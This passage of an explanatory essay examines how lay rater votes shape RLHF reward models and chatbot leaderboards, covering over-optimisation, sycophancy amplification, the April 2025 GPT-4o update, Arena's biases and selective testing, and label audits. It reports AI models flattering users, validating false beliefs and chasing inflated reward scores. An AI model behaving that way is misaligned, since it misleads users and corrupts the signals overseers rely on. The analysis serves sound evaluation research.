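The guarantee is about agreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Suppose answer A gives the false school theory of lift, B is correct and C is nonsense. A slim majority of misinformed raters prefers A to B, so training on the majority labels gives A the top score. Training on the raw votes would have put B first. With other vote counts, the majority labels could put the correct answer first when the raw votes would not. The choice between majority labels and raw votes matters only when raters compare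 three or more answers to a prompt, as they did for InstructGPT. With two answers, both methods put the majority's favourite first.

### Optimising past the point where the score means quality

A reward model is useful as long as higher scores go with better answers. But training pushes the language model towards the highest-scoring answers, including ones that the reward model overrates. After some point, the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and Wu cites a 2022 study by Leo Gao and colleagues as evidence that it happens.

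Wu tested how label errors affect a simple form of optimisation called best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. He generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and graded the picks with a reward model trained on the unflipped labels. The more training labels he had flipped, the less the picks improved, and with half flipped they were no better than random picks. Yet every reward model's own scores rose steadily with N. The highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight, even if the scores are random, so a rising reward is no evidence that answers are getting better. Wu's grader was trained on labels from the same crowd, so his experiment can show the effect of random errors but not of errors the raters share.

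For shared errors, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* provides a theory. It starts from a standard result about what RLHF would produce if the optimisation worked perfectly:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π_base is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, π_β is that probability after training, and r is the reward. The number β measures how strongly training favors high-reward answers, and it is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is smaller.

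Suppose that on some prompt the starting model gives a correct hedged answer 80% of the time and a wrong confident one 20% of the time. With the score gaps from the earlier example, training changes the share of wrong answers as follows:

| β | Reward from single votes (gap 0.5) | Reward from majorities of five (gap 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 39% |
| 2 | 40% | 62% |
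| 4 | 65% | 92% |

Raters preferred the wrong answer by only 62 to 38, but strong optimisation makes the model give it almost every time. Majority labels speed this up because they widen the gap between the scores. A developer could offset that with a smaller β, but not by collecting more votes of the same kind. The size of the gap doesn't affect best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. Best-of-N picks a wrong answer 59% of the time when it chooses from four answers and 97% of the time when it chooses from sixteen.

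The example leaves out correct answers that sound confident, which would score highest. If the model can write them, training will favour them, and the raters' bias will do little harm to accuracy. The bias is most dangerous when the model doesn't know the answer or when an honest answer has to be uncertain.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* applies this reasoning to prompts that imply a false belief. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the reward model can reproduce raters' preferences exactly, this happens when the raters' average log-odds favour agreement. Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons without meeting this condition, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. The effect is also smaller when the starting model almost always corrects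 the user, because training then has few agreeing answers to amplify.

To see how often the condition holds, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This supports the theory about optimisation, but the researchers didn't trace the reward models' preferences back to particular raters.

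The paper also conjectures that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. Anthropic's crowd workers rated replies in their own conversations, and chatbot users do the same when they click a thumbs-up. Nobody has tested this conjecture yet, but a developer could do so cheaply by having other people rate a sample of the same replies.

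### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which millions of people used through ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

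The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside OpenAI's rewards for answers that are correct, safe and in line with its written policies. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought user ratings had probably amplified the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

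This is a plausible real case of the mechanism in the theory, but the explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company published no figures that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The episode also doesn't directly test majority labels, because a thumbs-up is one user's verdict on one reply.

The decision to release the update is closer to a majority vote. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users, and their ratings, choices and usage suggested that they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to check this. It sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to treat such concerns as grounds for blocking a launch, even when users like the new model.

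## Ranking finished models by lay votes

Lay votes also help determine which finished models people consider best. In one method, several raters label each item in a fixed test set, for example by deciding whether a comment is toxic, and the majority label becomes the answer key. A model's score is the share of items on which it matches the key.

The other method is a public website where people vote on answers to their own questions. The best known began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Usually nobody else judges the same pair of answers, so individual items have no majority vote. Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes and gives each model one rating.

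Errors that raters share distort both methods. In the earlier mixture of easy and misleading items, the majority vote of a very large group is wrong on the misleading items, which make up a fifth of the total. When models are scored against those votes, one that answers every item correctly gets 80%, while one that makes the same mistakes as the majority gets 100%.

On a public site, a large number of votes can make a shared bias look like a solid result. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B, and voters who could check the answers would choose A 52% of the time. The actual voters can't check, and B's confident tone lowers A's share to 48%. After 1,000 votes, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points, which is too wide to show which model voters prefer. After 100,000 votes, the margin is about 0.3 points, and B has a clear lead despite being less accurate.

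### Dividing a budget between items and raters

Anyone building a fixed test set must choose between more items and more raters per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examined this choice with a simulator that generates human ratings and responses from two models, one deliberately worse. The researchers checked which test designs could detect the difference between the models at the usual 5% significance level, using totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings.

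They fitted the simulator to five sets of real ratings and compared several ways of scoring a model. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common response matches the raters' most common response. Total variation measures how far the whole spread of responses differs. If 70% of raters call a comment toxic but only 50% of the model's responses do, the distance is 20 percentage points. The table shows the smallest budget that worked for each score, written as items × raters per item:

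| Dataset | What raters judged | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Social media comments | 2,500 × 1 | About 8 × 120 |
| DICES | Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 × 1 | About 6 × 80 |
| D3code | Offensiveness, with raters from 21 countries | 1,250 × 2 | About 7 × 140 |
| JobsQ1 | Point of view in tweets about jobs | 250 × 1 | About 6 × 40 |
| JobsQ3 | Job changes in the same tweets | 5 × 100 | About 1 × 240 |

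Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few and that developers often need more than ten. This is right if the developer wants to measure the spread of opinion. But when the majority label was the answer key, one or two raters per item did best on four of the five datasets, so even three may be too many. The exception, JobsQ3, has twelve possible answers, which presumably makes the most common one harder to identify from a few ratings.

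In simulations based on the Toxicity data, with a budget of 2,500 ratings, the better model had the higher accuracy in 86% of tests with one rating per item, 70% with five, and 41% with a hundred ratings on each of 25 items. Earlier studies seem to disagree about how to divide a budget between more items and more ratings per item, perhaps because they used different scores. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) favoured rating many documents once over rating half as many twice, while *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can be worthwhile.

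Korn and Welty also say that about 1,000 ratings can be enough for a reproducible test. That is encouraging for small developers, but the last column of the table shows how few items such a budget may cover. Eight comments may be enough in a simulation that draws every comment from one fitted distribution, but a real test with eight comments would miss many kinds of abuse. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked their results by collecting new ratings, which their lab couldn't afford.

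The budgets may also be too low. In practice one person judges many items, so that person's habits affect all of them. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), takes this into account. For one measure of error, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on Toxicity.

In these studies, a test is reliable if new items and new raters from the same population would produce the same winner, so a misconception common in that population doesn't make a test less reliable.

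### Adjusting for length and formatting

Arena's voters tend to reward long, heavily formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site adjusts for this by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z))}$$

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between their answers, and γ, which Arena estimates from all the votes, is the effect of that difference. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives a z of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

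Suppose the length coefficient γ is 1 and model A's answers are always three times as long as model B's. Then z is 0.5, and length alone would give A 62% of the votes. If A does win 62%, the two models' adjusted ratings are equal.

When the site first made this adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had a much larger effect than formatting.

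The adjustment assumes that voters who choose longer answers are responding to style. But an answer may be longer because it explains a step that the other skips, in which case the adjustment removes credit the model deserved. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would need randomised trials to separate the effects of style and substance.

The formula also assumes that a given difference in style has the same effect on every question. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so in August 2025 the site went back to unadjusted scores for search while it studied the difference.

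Arena has since found other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had already been talking to. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

This approach works only for features that Arena can identify in every answer. If the two explanations of lift have the same length and formatting, z is zero and the vote for the false one counts in full. Votes won by invented citations or unjustified confidence also count in full in such cases. Arena could add a term for false claims only if someone had already checked which claims were false.

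### Close scores and selective testing

A list of ranks can also make a tiny difference look important. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' ratings, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes changed the top model.

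This is a worst case, because the researchers deliberately removed the votes that kept the leader in first place. The result mainly shows that the top models were practically tied. MT-bench rankings were harder to change, which the researchers attribute to its expert raters and carefully written prompts. But they also found that how easily a ranking changes depends on the gaps between scores, so a test with wider gaps could look robust whoever the raters were.

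Deliberate manipulation is a separate risk. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that a few hundred planted votes can change the top rankings. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. This should remove some arbitrary votes, but not votes from people who sincerely prefer a wrong answer.

Companies can also influence a ranking by choosing which version of a model to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. The site let companies keep the scores of unreleased versions private. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking.

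Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model and received scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores don't show a real difference, but a company could still publish the higher one. If 27 identical copies each had a margin of error of 21 points, about the same as in this experiment, the highest-scoring copy would on average score about 21 points too high. A lead of that size would imply that it wins 53% of votes against an equally good model, instead of 50%.

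The two sides also disagree about how large the effect is in practice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures from its simulation. In one passage, testing 10 versions gains about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 versions gains about 50. Arena says these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

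Arena is probably right that the effect of luck on a model's score fades, because new votes are independent of the ones the company used to choose which version to release. But new votes don't cancel the advantage of releasing whichever version best suits Arena's voters. Helping companies find their best models is good, as Arena believes, as long as voters reward the right qualities.

Llama 4 illustrates the problem. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised "to optimize for human preference". The site then added the publicly available version as a separate entry.

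Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena data helps a model. When they raised its share of the training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added Arena data helped little on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses a model judge instead of human votes, so the experiment doesn't show how much the training would raise a model's Arena rating.

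Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow companies to test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. If a company later releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published and for a limit on how many versions a company can test at a time, for example three, but the rules include neither requirement.

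Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models, and it requires a company that wants a score listed before launch to confirm in writing that the public model will be identical. It usually shows all public models equally often, whereas the policy in LMArena (2025) gave higher-scoring models more comparisons.

### Expert rankings

In November 2025 the site introduced an Expert ranking, based on the 5.5% of prompts that show the most depth of reasoning and specificity. It also added eight occupational rankings, including one for medicine and healthcare. Arena's changelog describes how the site selects the prompts for these rankings but mentions no check on the voters' qualifications.

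A difficult medical prompt may come from a doctor or from a patient who has pasted in a test report. Even a doctor may be asking because she doesn't know the answer. These rankings therefore show which models people prefer on difficult or specialised questions, which is useful, but not which models a panel of experts would prefer.

Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked models on longer tasks, using signals such as whether the user downloads a file or asks for another attempt. These signals reflect behaviour instead of a stated preference, but a user may still download a spreadsheet with a wrong formula. Some of Arena's other signals are closer to an outside check, such as one that uses a model judge to decide whether the commands the ranked model ran on a computer failed.

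### Deciding whether to trust a ranking

Suppose a pharmacy wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about doses, and one model leads the medicine and healthcare ranking. Before relying on that result, the pharmacy should ask four questions:

1. What did the site ask people to judge? Arena's voters choose the better answer overall, so a model can earn votes for clarity, tone or completeness as well as for a correct dose.
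2. Who voted? Most votes come from whoever wrote the prompt. They may resemble the pharmacy's customers, which makes them good judges of whether an answer is easy to follow.
3. Could the voters have seen an error? Someone who asks for a web page can see that a button doesn't work. A wrong dose looks just like a right one, unless the voter already knows the answer or looks it up.
4. Does an independent measure agree? The pharmacy could have a pharmacist mark the leading models' answers to its customers' most common questions, without knowing which model wrote which. Another public vote wouldn't be independent, and neither would a model judge that had learned from such votes.

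## Checking labels and correcting them

A blind test like the pharmacist's also works on labels. It is the best way to find errors that raters share, but experts are expensive, so a developer may want to start with cheaper checks.

### Five checks

The easiest check is to show raters some pairs twice, a few days apart. A rater who chooses A on Monday and B on Thursday was careless at least once, or didn't have much of a preference. Repeat items don't reveal mistakes that a rater makes consistently, because someone who believes the false explanation of lift often taught in school will choose it both times.

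The developer can also reverse the order of the answers the second time a rater sees them. If the rater picks the left-hand answer both times, position probably decided the vote. Reversing the order can't detect a preference for longer or more confident-sounding answers.

Developers can also mix in test pairs whose better answer they already know. These expose raters who click at random, answer wrongly on purpose or lack the knowledge the pairs require. However, a good score on arithmetic pairs is weak evidence that a rater can judge physics answers, and raters can pass obvious pairs without reading carefully.

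Planted errors are a harder test. An expert copies a correct answer and makes one claim in it false, without changing the length, tone or number of citations. Some raters see the original and others the altered copy, and the developer records how often a majority calls each version correct. If majorities reject 30 of 50 altered answers, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 72%. That rate applies only to the kinds of error the expert planted, so a test made up of wrong dates doesn't measure whether raters notice a missing side effect.

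None of these checks shows how many of the developer's real labels are wrong. To estimate that, the developer needs a blind audit, in which experts judge a random sample of the labeled pairs without seeing how anyone voted. The sample has to include unanimous items, because shared errors often produce unanimous votes. An audit can miss mistakes that the experts share with the raters. A tired expert can also make a correct label look wrong, so a second expert should check any labels the first expert disagrees with.

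### Raters without a settled preference

Repeat items sometimes reveal that a rater had no preference to record. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels used to train chatbots are no better. They sort labels by how much they reveal about what the rater values:

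- A non-attitude reveals nothing, because the rater answered only to complete the task.
- A constructed preference reveals a little. The rater formed it on the spot from whatever stood out, so different wording might have changed it.
- A measurement artefact reveals a fault in the process, such as a misread scale.
- A genuine preference reveals the most, and stays much the same over time and across different wordings.

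To tell them apart, the researchers propose checking whether a rater is consistent when the same item returns later, when the wording or order changes, and across related items. However, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass these checks even if the developer meant "informative".

The researchers applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In 20% of 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical items scored by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They then classified 44 inconsistent cases in which the items were exactly the same, calling 25 of them non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Since the researchers classified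 only inconsistent cases, these figures don't mean that most labels are non-attitudes.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. They report inconsistency in 36% of comparisons, but that figure is misleading because four of the seven prompt pairs differ in meaning, and the researchers expected those pairs to get different scores. For the three pairs that mean the same thing, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

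Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority vote on harm for 18.6% of prompts. On average, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing the less consistent half would raise the average score by only about half that gap, though the paper's abstract presents the full 13 points as the shift that filtering causes.

The filter surely removes some noise, such as differing ratings of "Hi there!" It doesn't seem to exclude an identifiable group, since the raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of their inconsistency. But it removes more raters who see less harm, and it may favour extreme raters, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. There were no reference labels for harm, so the 18.6% shows how much the verdicts depend on who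 votes, not that the new verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the trained model.

A developer can reduce the risk by discarding only a rater's contradictory ratings and keeping the rest. It should also check how many verdicts change when it removes the same number of raters at random, because some close votes will change whichever raters it removes.

### An audit of 10,000 labels

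Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs with three votes each. Raters were unanimous on 70% of them and split two to one on the rest. A blind audit finds that 8% of the unanimous labels and 35% of the split ones are wrong. That makes 560 errors in the 7,000 unanimous pairs and 1,050 in the 3,000 split pairs, for a total error rate of 16.1%.

If the developer sends only the split pairs to experts who never make mistakes, it pays for 3,000 judgements and removes 1,050 errors, or about one for every three judgements. The 560 remaining errors are all in unanimous pairs, where finding one takes 12.5 judgements on average. Starting with the split pairs is therefore efficient, but a developer that had never audited the unanimous pairs might think its labels were now all correct.

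The audit may also show where the unanimous errors are. Suppose 1,000 of the unanimous pairs are about medicine and contain 300 of the 560 errors. The table shows what happens if the developer checks these as well, and what happens if its experts are right only 90% of the time:

| Pairs sent to an expert | Judgements | Errors left, perfect experts | Errors left, 90% accurate experts |
|---|---|---|---|
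| None | 0 | 1,610 | 1,610 |
| Split pairs | 3,000 | 560 | 860 |
| Split pairs and unanimous medical pairs | 4,000 | 260 | 660 |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

When experts make mistakes, having them check every pair leaves more errors than having them check 4,000. An expert who is wrong 10% of the time makes 700 mistakes on the 7,000 unanimous pairs, which had only 560 wrong labels before the check. It is sensible to change a unanimous label only if two experts independently reject it.

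The developer would also have to estimate the 8% from a sample. If experts found 24 errors in 300 unanimous pairs, the 95% confidence interval would run from 5.4% to 11.6%, or from about 380 to 810 errors in the full set. A sample of 50 with no errors would still be compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

### Matching the remedy to the error

Once an audit has shown what kinds of mistakes raters make, the developer can choose a remedy:

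| Remedy | What it can reduce | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More time, with sources | Guesses and unchecked claims | The source may contain the same mistake |
| Separate questions for correctness and style | Votes for style that count as votes for truth | Raters may still believe something false |
| Rubrics | Raters judging by different criteria | The criteria may be wrong or incomplete |
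| Routing to experts | Lack of knowledge | The routing rule may miss the item |
| Written critiques | Overlooked flaws | A mistaken critique may persuade |
| Debate between models | One-sided persuasion | The wrong side may argue better |

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025) tested the value of sources by having the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. They trained a reward model on each set and compared it with a starting model that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had rubric-like guidelines written by a language model for each pair, and by 3.2 when they also followed a strict protocol for using search engines and AI assistants. The protocol required a search for fact-checking tasks and left the final decision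 to the annotator.

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. The largest gain is probably real, but it is indirect evidence of label accuracy, because the researchers measured the trained model rather than the labels.

Asking separate questions gives the developer several labels per answer to combine. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) combines them in a fixed order of priority. When the supplied documents contain the answer to a legal question, a response that attempts it beats one that declines. If both attempt it, they are compared first on whether the documents support them, then on legal correctness, and then on completeness. When the documents lack the answer, declining wins. Because the priorities are explicit, a lawyer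 could object to them, for example by arguing that correctness should come before support from the documents. Language models supplied all the labels, so the project shows how to design such a scheme but not how well people would apply it.

Rubrics help most when raters interpret the question differently. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, for example, a clearer rule raised agreement among raters. A rubric can make up for missing knowledge only if it states the fact that raters need.

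Two signals can be used to route items that need attention: a split vote and a model's lack of confidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested the second signal at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Lay raters, who could search the web, judged whether each sentence was accurate. They matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. If errors had been independent and all sentences equally hard, five votes would have reached about 90%.

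A fact-checking model was more accurate overall, at 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, against 71.3% for the raters' majority. Using the raters' labels on those sentences and the model's on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which inflates the result a little. A developer could send the uncertain items to experts instead, which would probably help more on specialist subjects.

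### Help that misleads

Jain and colleagues also gave raters nine kinds of help from the fact-checking model. These are the results for four of them on the 280 hard sentences, compared with raters who had no AI help:

| What raters saw | When the model's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%, against 71.3%) | No significant change (64.0%, against 61.5%) |
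| The same, plus the model's reasoning and verdict | Much better (86%) | Significantly worse |
| Two such explanations arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the quotations raised accuracy overall, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The reasoning and verdict helped more when the model was right, but they also led raters to repeat its mistakes.

In another round, majority votes from raters who saw the quotations were right on 84.5% of the hard sentences, and combining those votes with the model's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy overall. Some of these raters had taken part before, so practice may explain part of the gain. As raters gained practice, the quotations stopped helping and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate. A developer who gives raters an assistant should therefore keep testing whether it helps.

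*Show me the evidence* (2026) is more favourable to explanations. In its experiment, people who saw explanations that picked out relevant evidence and related it to the model's verdict didn't follow wrong advice more often than people who received advice without an explanation. This doesn't contradict the DeepMind result, because the comparison wasn't with people working alone. The paper also warns that quotations taken out of context could be highly persuasive.

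Critiques carry a similar risk. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) is a model that points out flaws in other models' output. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

In a debate, an opponent can challenge a mistaken argument. Among tests from 2022 to 2024, the earliest found that short debates didn't help judges, while later ones found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested debate without that advantage. People chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three short turns, and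 chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This evidence is encouraging but not strong. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. With roughly a hundred people in each group, the nine-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance, and 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing.

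Voting after the debate worked better, raising the accuracy of majority labels from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighting votes by the raters' stated confidence raised it to 65.3%, but discussing the debate in a group before voting did not improve accuracy further. Confidence could also help developers decide which items to send elsewhere for labelling, since judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time. Only 28% of judgements were that confident, so a developer who trusted only those would have to send most items elsewhere.

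The single-turn debate format in the DeepMind study made no clear difference. Those raters could already search the web, so they may have had less need for an opponent to help them spot false claims.

### Model judges as checkers

A model judge can disagree with a unanimous vote, so it may find some of the 560 errors that routing split pairs would miss. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used four language models to recheck labels in four datasets, where the question was whether a text agreed with a source. Whenever the models' combined verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the item without seeing either. The last column is calculated from the other two:

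| Dataset | Items on which models disputed the label | Items with a wrong label | Disputes in which the models were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The models found many real errors, but on three of the four datasets they were wrong in most cases where they disagreed with the label. Replacing every disputed label with the models' answer would have made those datasets worse. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong, so confidence is a good guide to which labels experts should check first.

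The researchers didn't recheck labels that the models agreed with, so any error that models and raters shared stayed in the data. The true error rates may be higher than the recheck found. The corrected labels also overstate the models' accuracy, because the recheck could change a label only in the models' favour.

Liu and colleagues combined people and models on a much larger scale. People labeled a trusted set of pairs, and a reward model trained on machine labels was tested on predicting those human labels. Where it failed, the system found up to eight similar pairs in a pool of public preference data with unverified labels. A group of language models then relabeled those pairs, using the most similar human-labeled pairs as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The system then filtered tens of millions more without human help, partly by checking whether each label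 matched the predictions of a model trained only on the human labels.

In a one-round test, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, while human labeling raised it by 2.3 over the starting model. Guiding the language models with similar human-labeled examples gave a score 0.9 points higher than letting them judge alone. Careful human labels were evidently worth paying for. But the method also spreads errors from the trusted set, so one misconception there could affect many machine labels.

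Nakamura and colleagues also had 13 models classify the political texts that their doctoral students had labeled, using the same rules. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. On the other seven tasks, the students' average alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. The crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did.

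For this kind of work, a recent model seems a better substitute for a careful reader than a crowd worker is. But the students had no training on the tasks, and the researchers say the study doesn't compare models with trained expert coders.

The models also disagreed with one another more on texts that divided the students, so a developer can use such disagreement to find unclear items. If some of these items have no single defensible label, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. For example, if a chatbot wins 480 of 900 clear comparisons and another 100 are ambiguous, its win rate is between 48% and 58%, so the developer can't conclude that it is better than its rival.

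On specialist subjects, the evidence against relying on models is older. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several leading models of 2024 and early 2025 with expert labels in finance, law and biomedicine. Four models that answered without extended reasoning matched the expert labels 64% to 69% of the time on average, but the results ranged from about 85% on one legal dataset to 45% on another. Newer models may do much better, but this variation is a reason for developers to test a model judge on their own task.

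### Testing a judge against people

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether a model can replace human raters. It asks whether the model is at least as close to the group as a typical member is, after allowing for its lower cost:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the model labels them too.
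2. The developer sets one person aside, say Nora. On each item, it counts how many of the other people's labels match hers and how many match the model's.
3. The model earns a point if it has at least as many matches as Nora, and Nora earns one if she has at least as many as the model. If they tie, both earn a point.
4. The developer tests whether the model's share of possible points is higher than Nora's share minus an allowance for cost, say 10 percentage points.
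5. It repeats this with each person set aside and adjusts for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed the test with at least one prompting method. Trying many combinations of model and prompt makes passing by chance more likely, so a developer should choose its judge on one set of items and run the test on another.

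The test is much fairer than requiring a model to match raters who disagree among themselves. But it measures how closely the model matches the raters, and if they share an error, the model shouldn't match them. Suppose three raters all label 80 items correctly and make the same mistake on another 20. A model that is right on all 100 items ties with each rater on 80 and loses on 20, so it earns 80% of the points and the rater earns 100%. The model fails even with a 10-percentage-point allowance, while a model that repeats all the raters' mistakes passes.

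Validating a judge against lay majorities and then using it to check them is circular. A judge chosen for agreeing with the raters will also agree with their shared errors, and that agreement will look like independent confirmation. The solution is to test the judge on items where someone has established the answer by other means, such as expert audits, calculations or planted errors. Calderon and colleagues also describe a version of their test that compares the model with a single expert.

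Models can also influence raters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 people on questions that have several plausible answers. Suggestions from a language model made the participants more confident but not faster. They adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels, and language models scored significantly higher when evaluated against those labels.

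A developer can avoid some of this influence by having raters record their own answers before they see the model's. The developer can then keep both answers and see what changed. For a test set, showing no suggestions is safer, though raters who secretly consult a chatbot will bring the same influence back.
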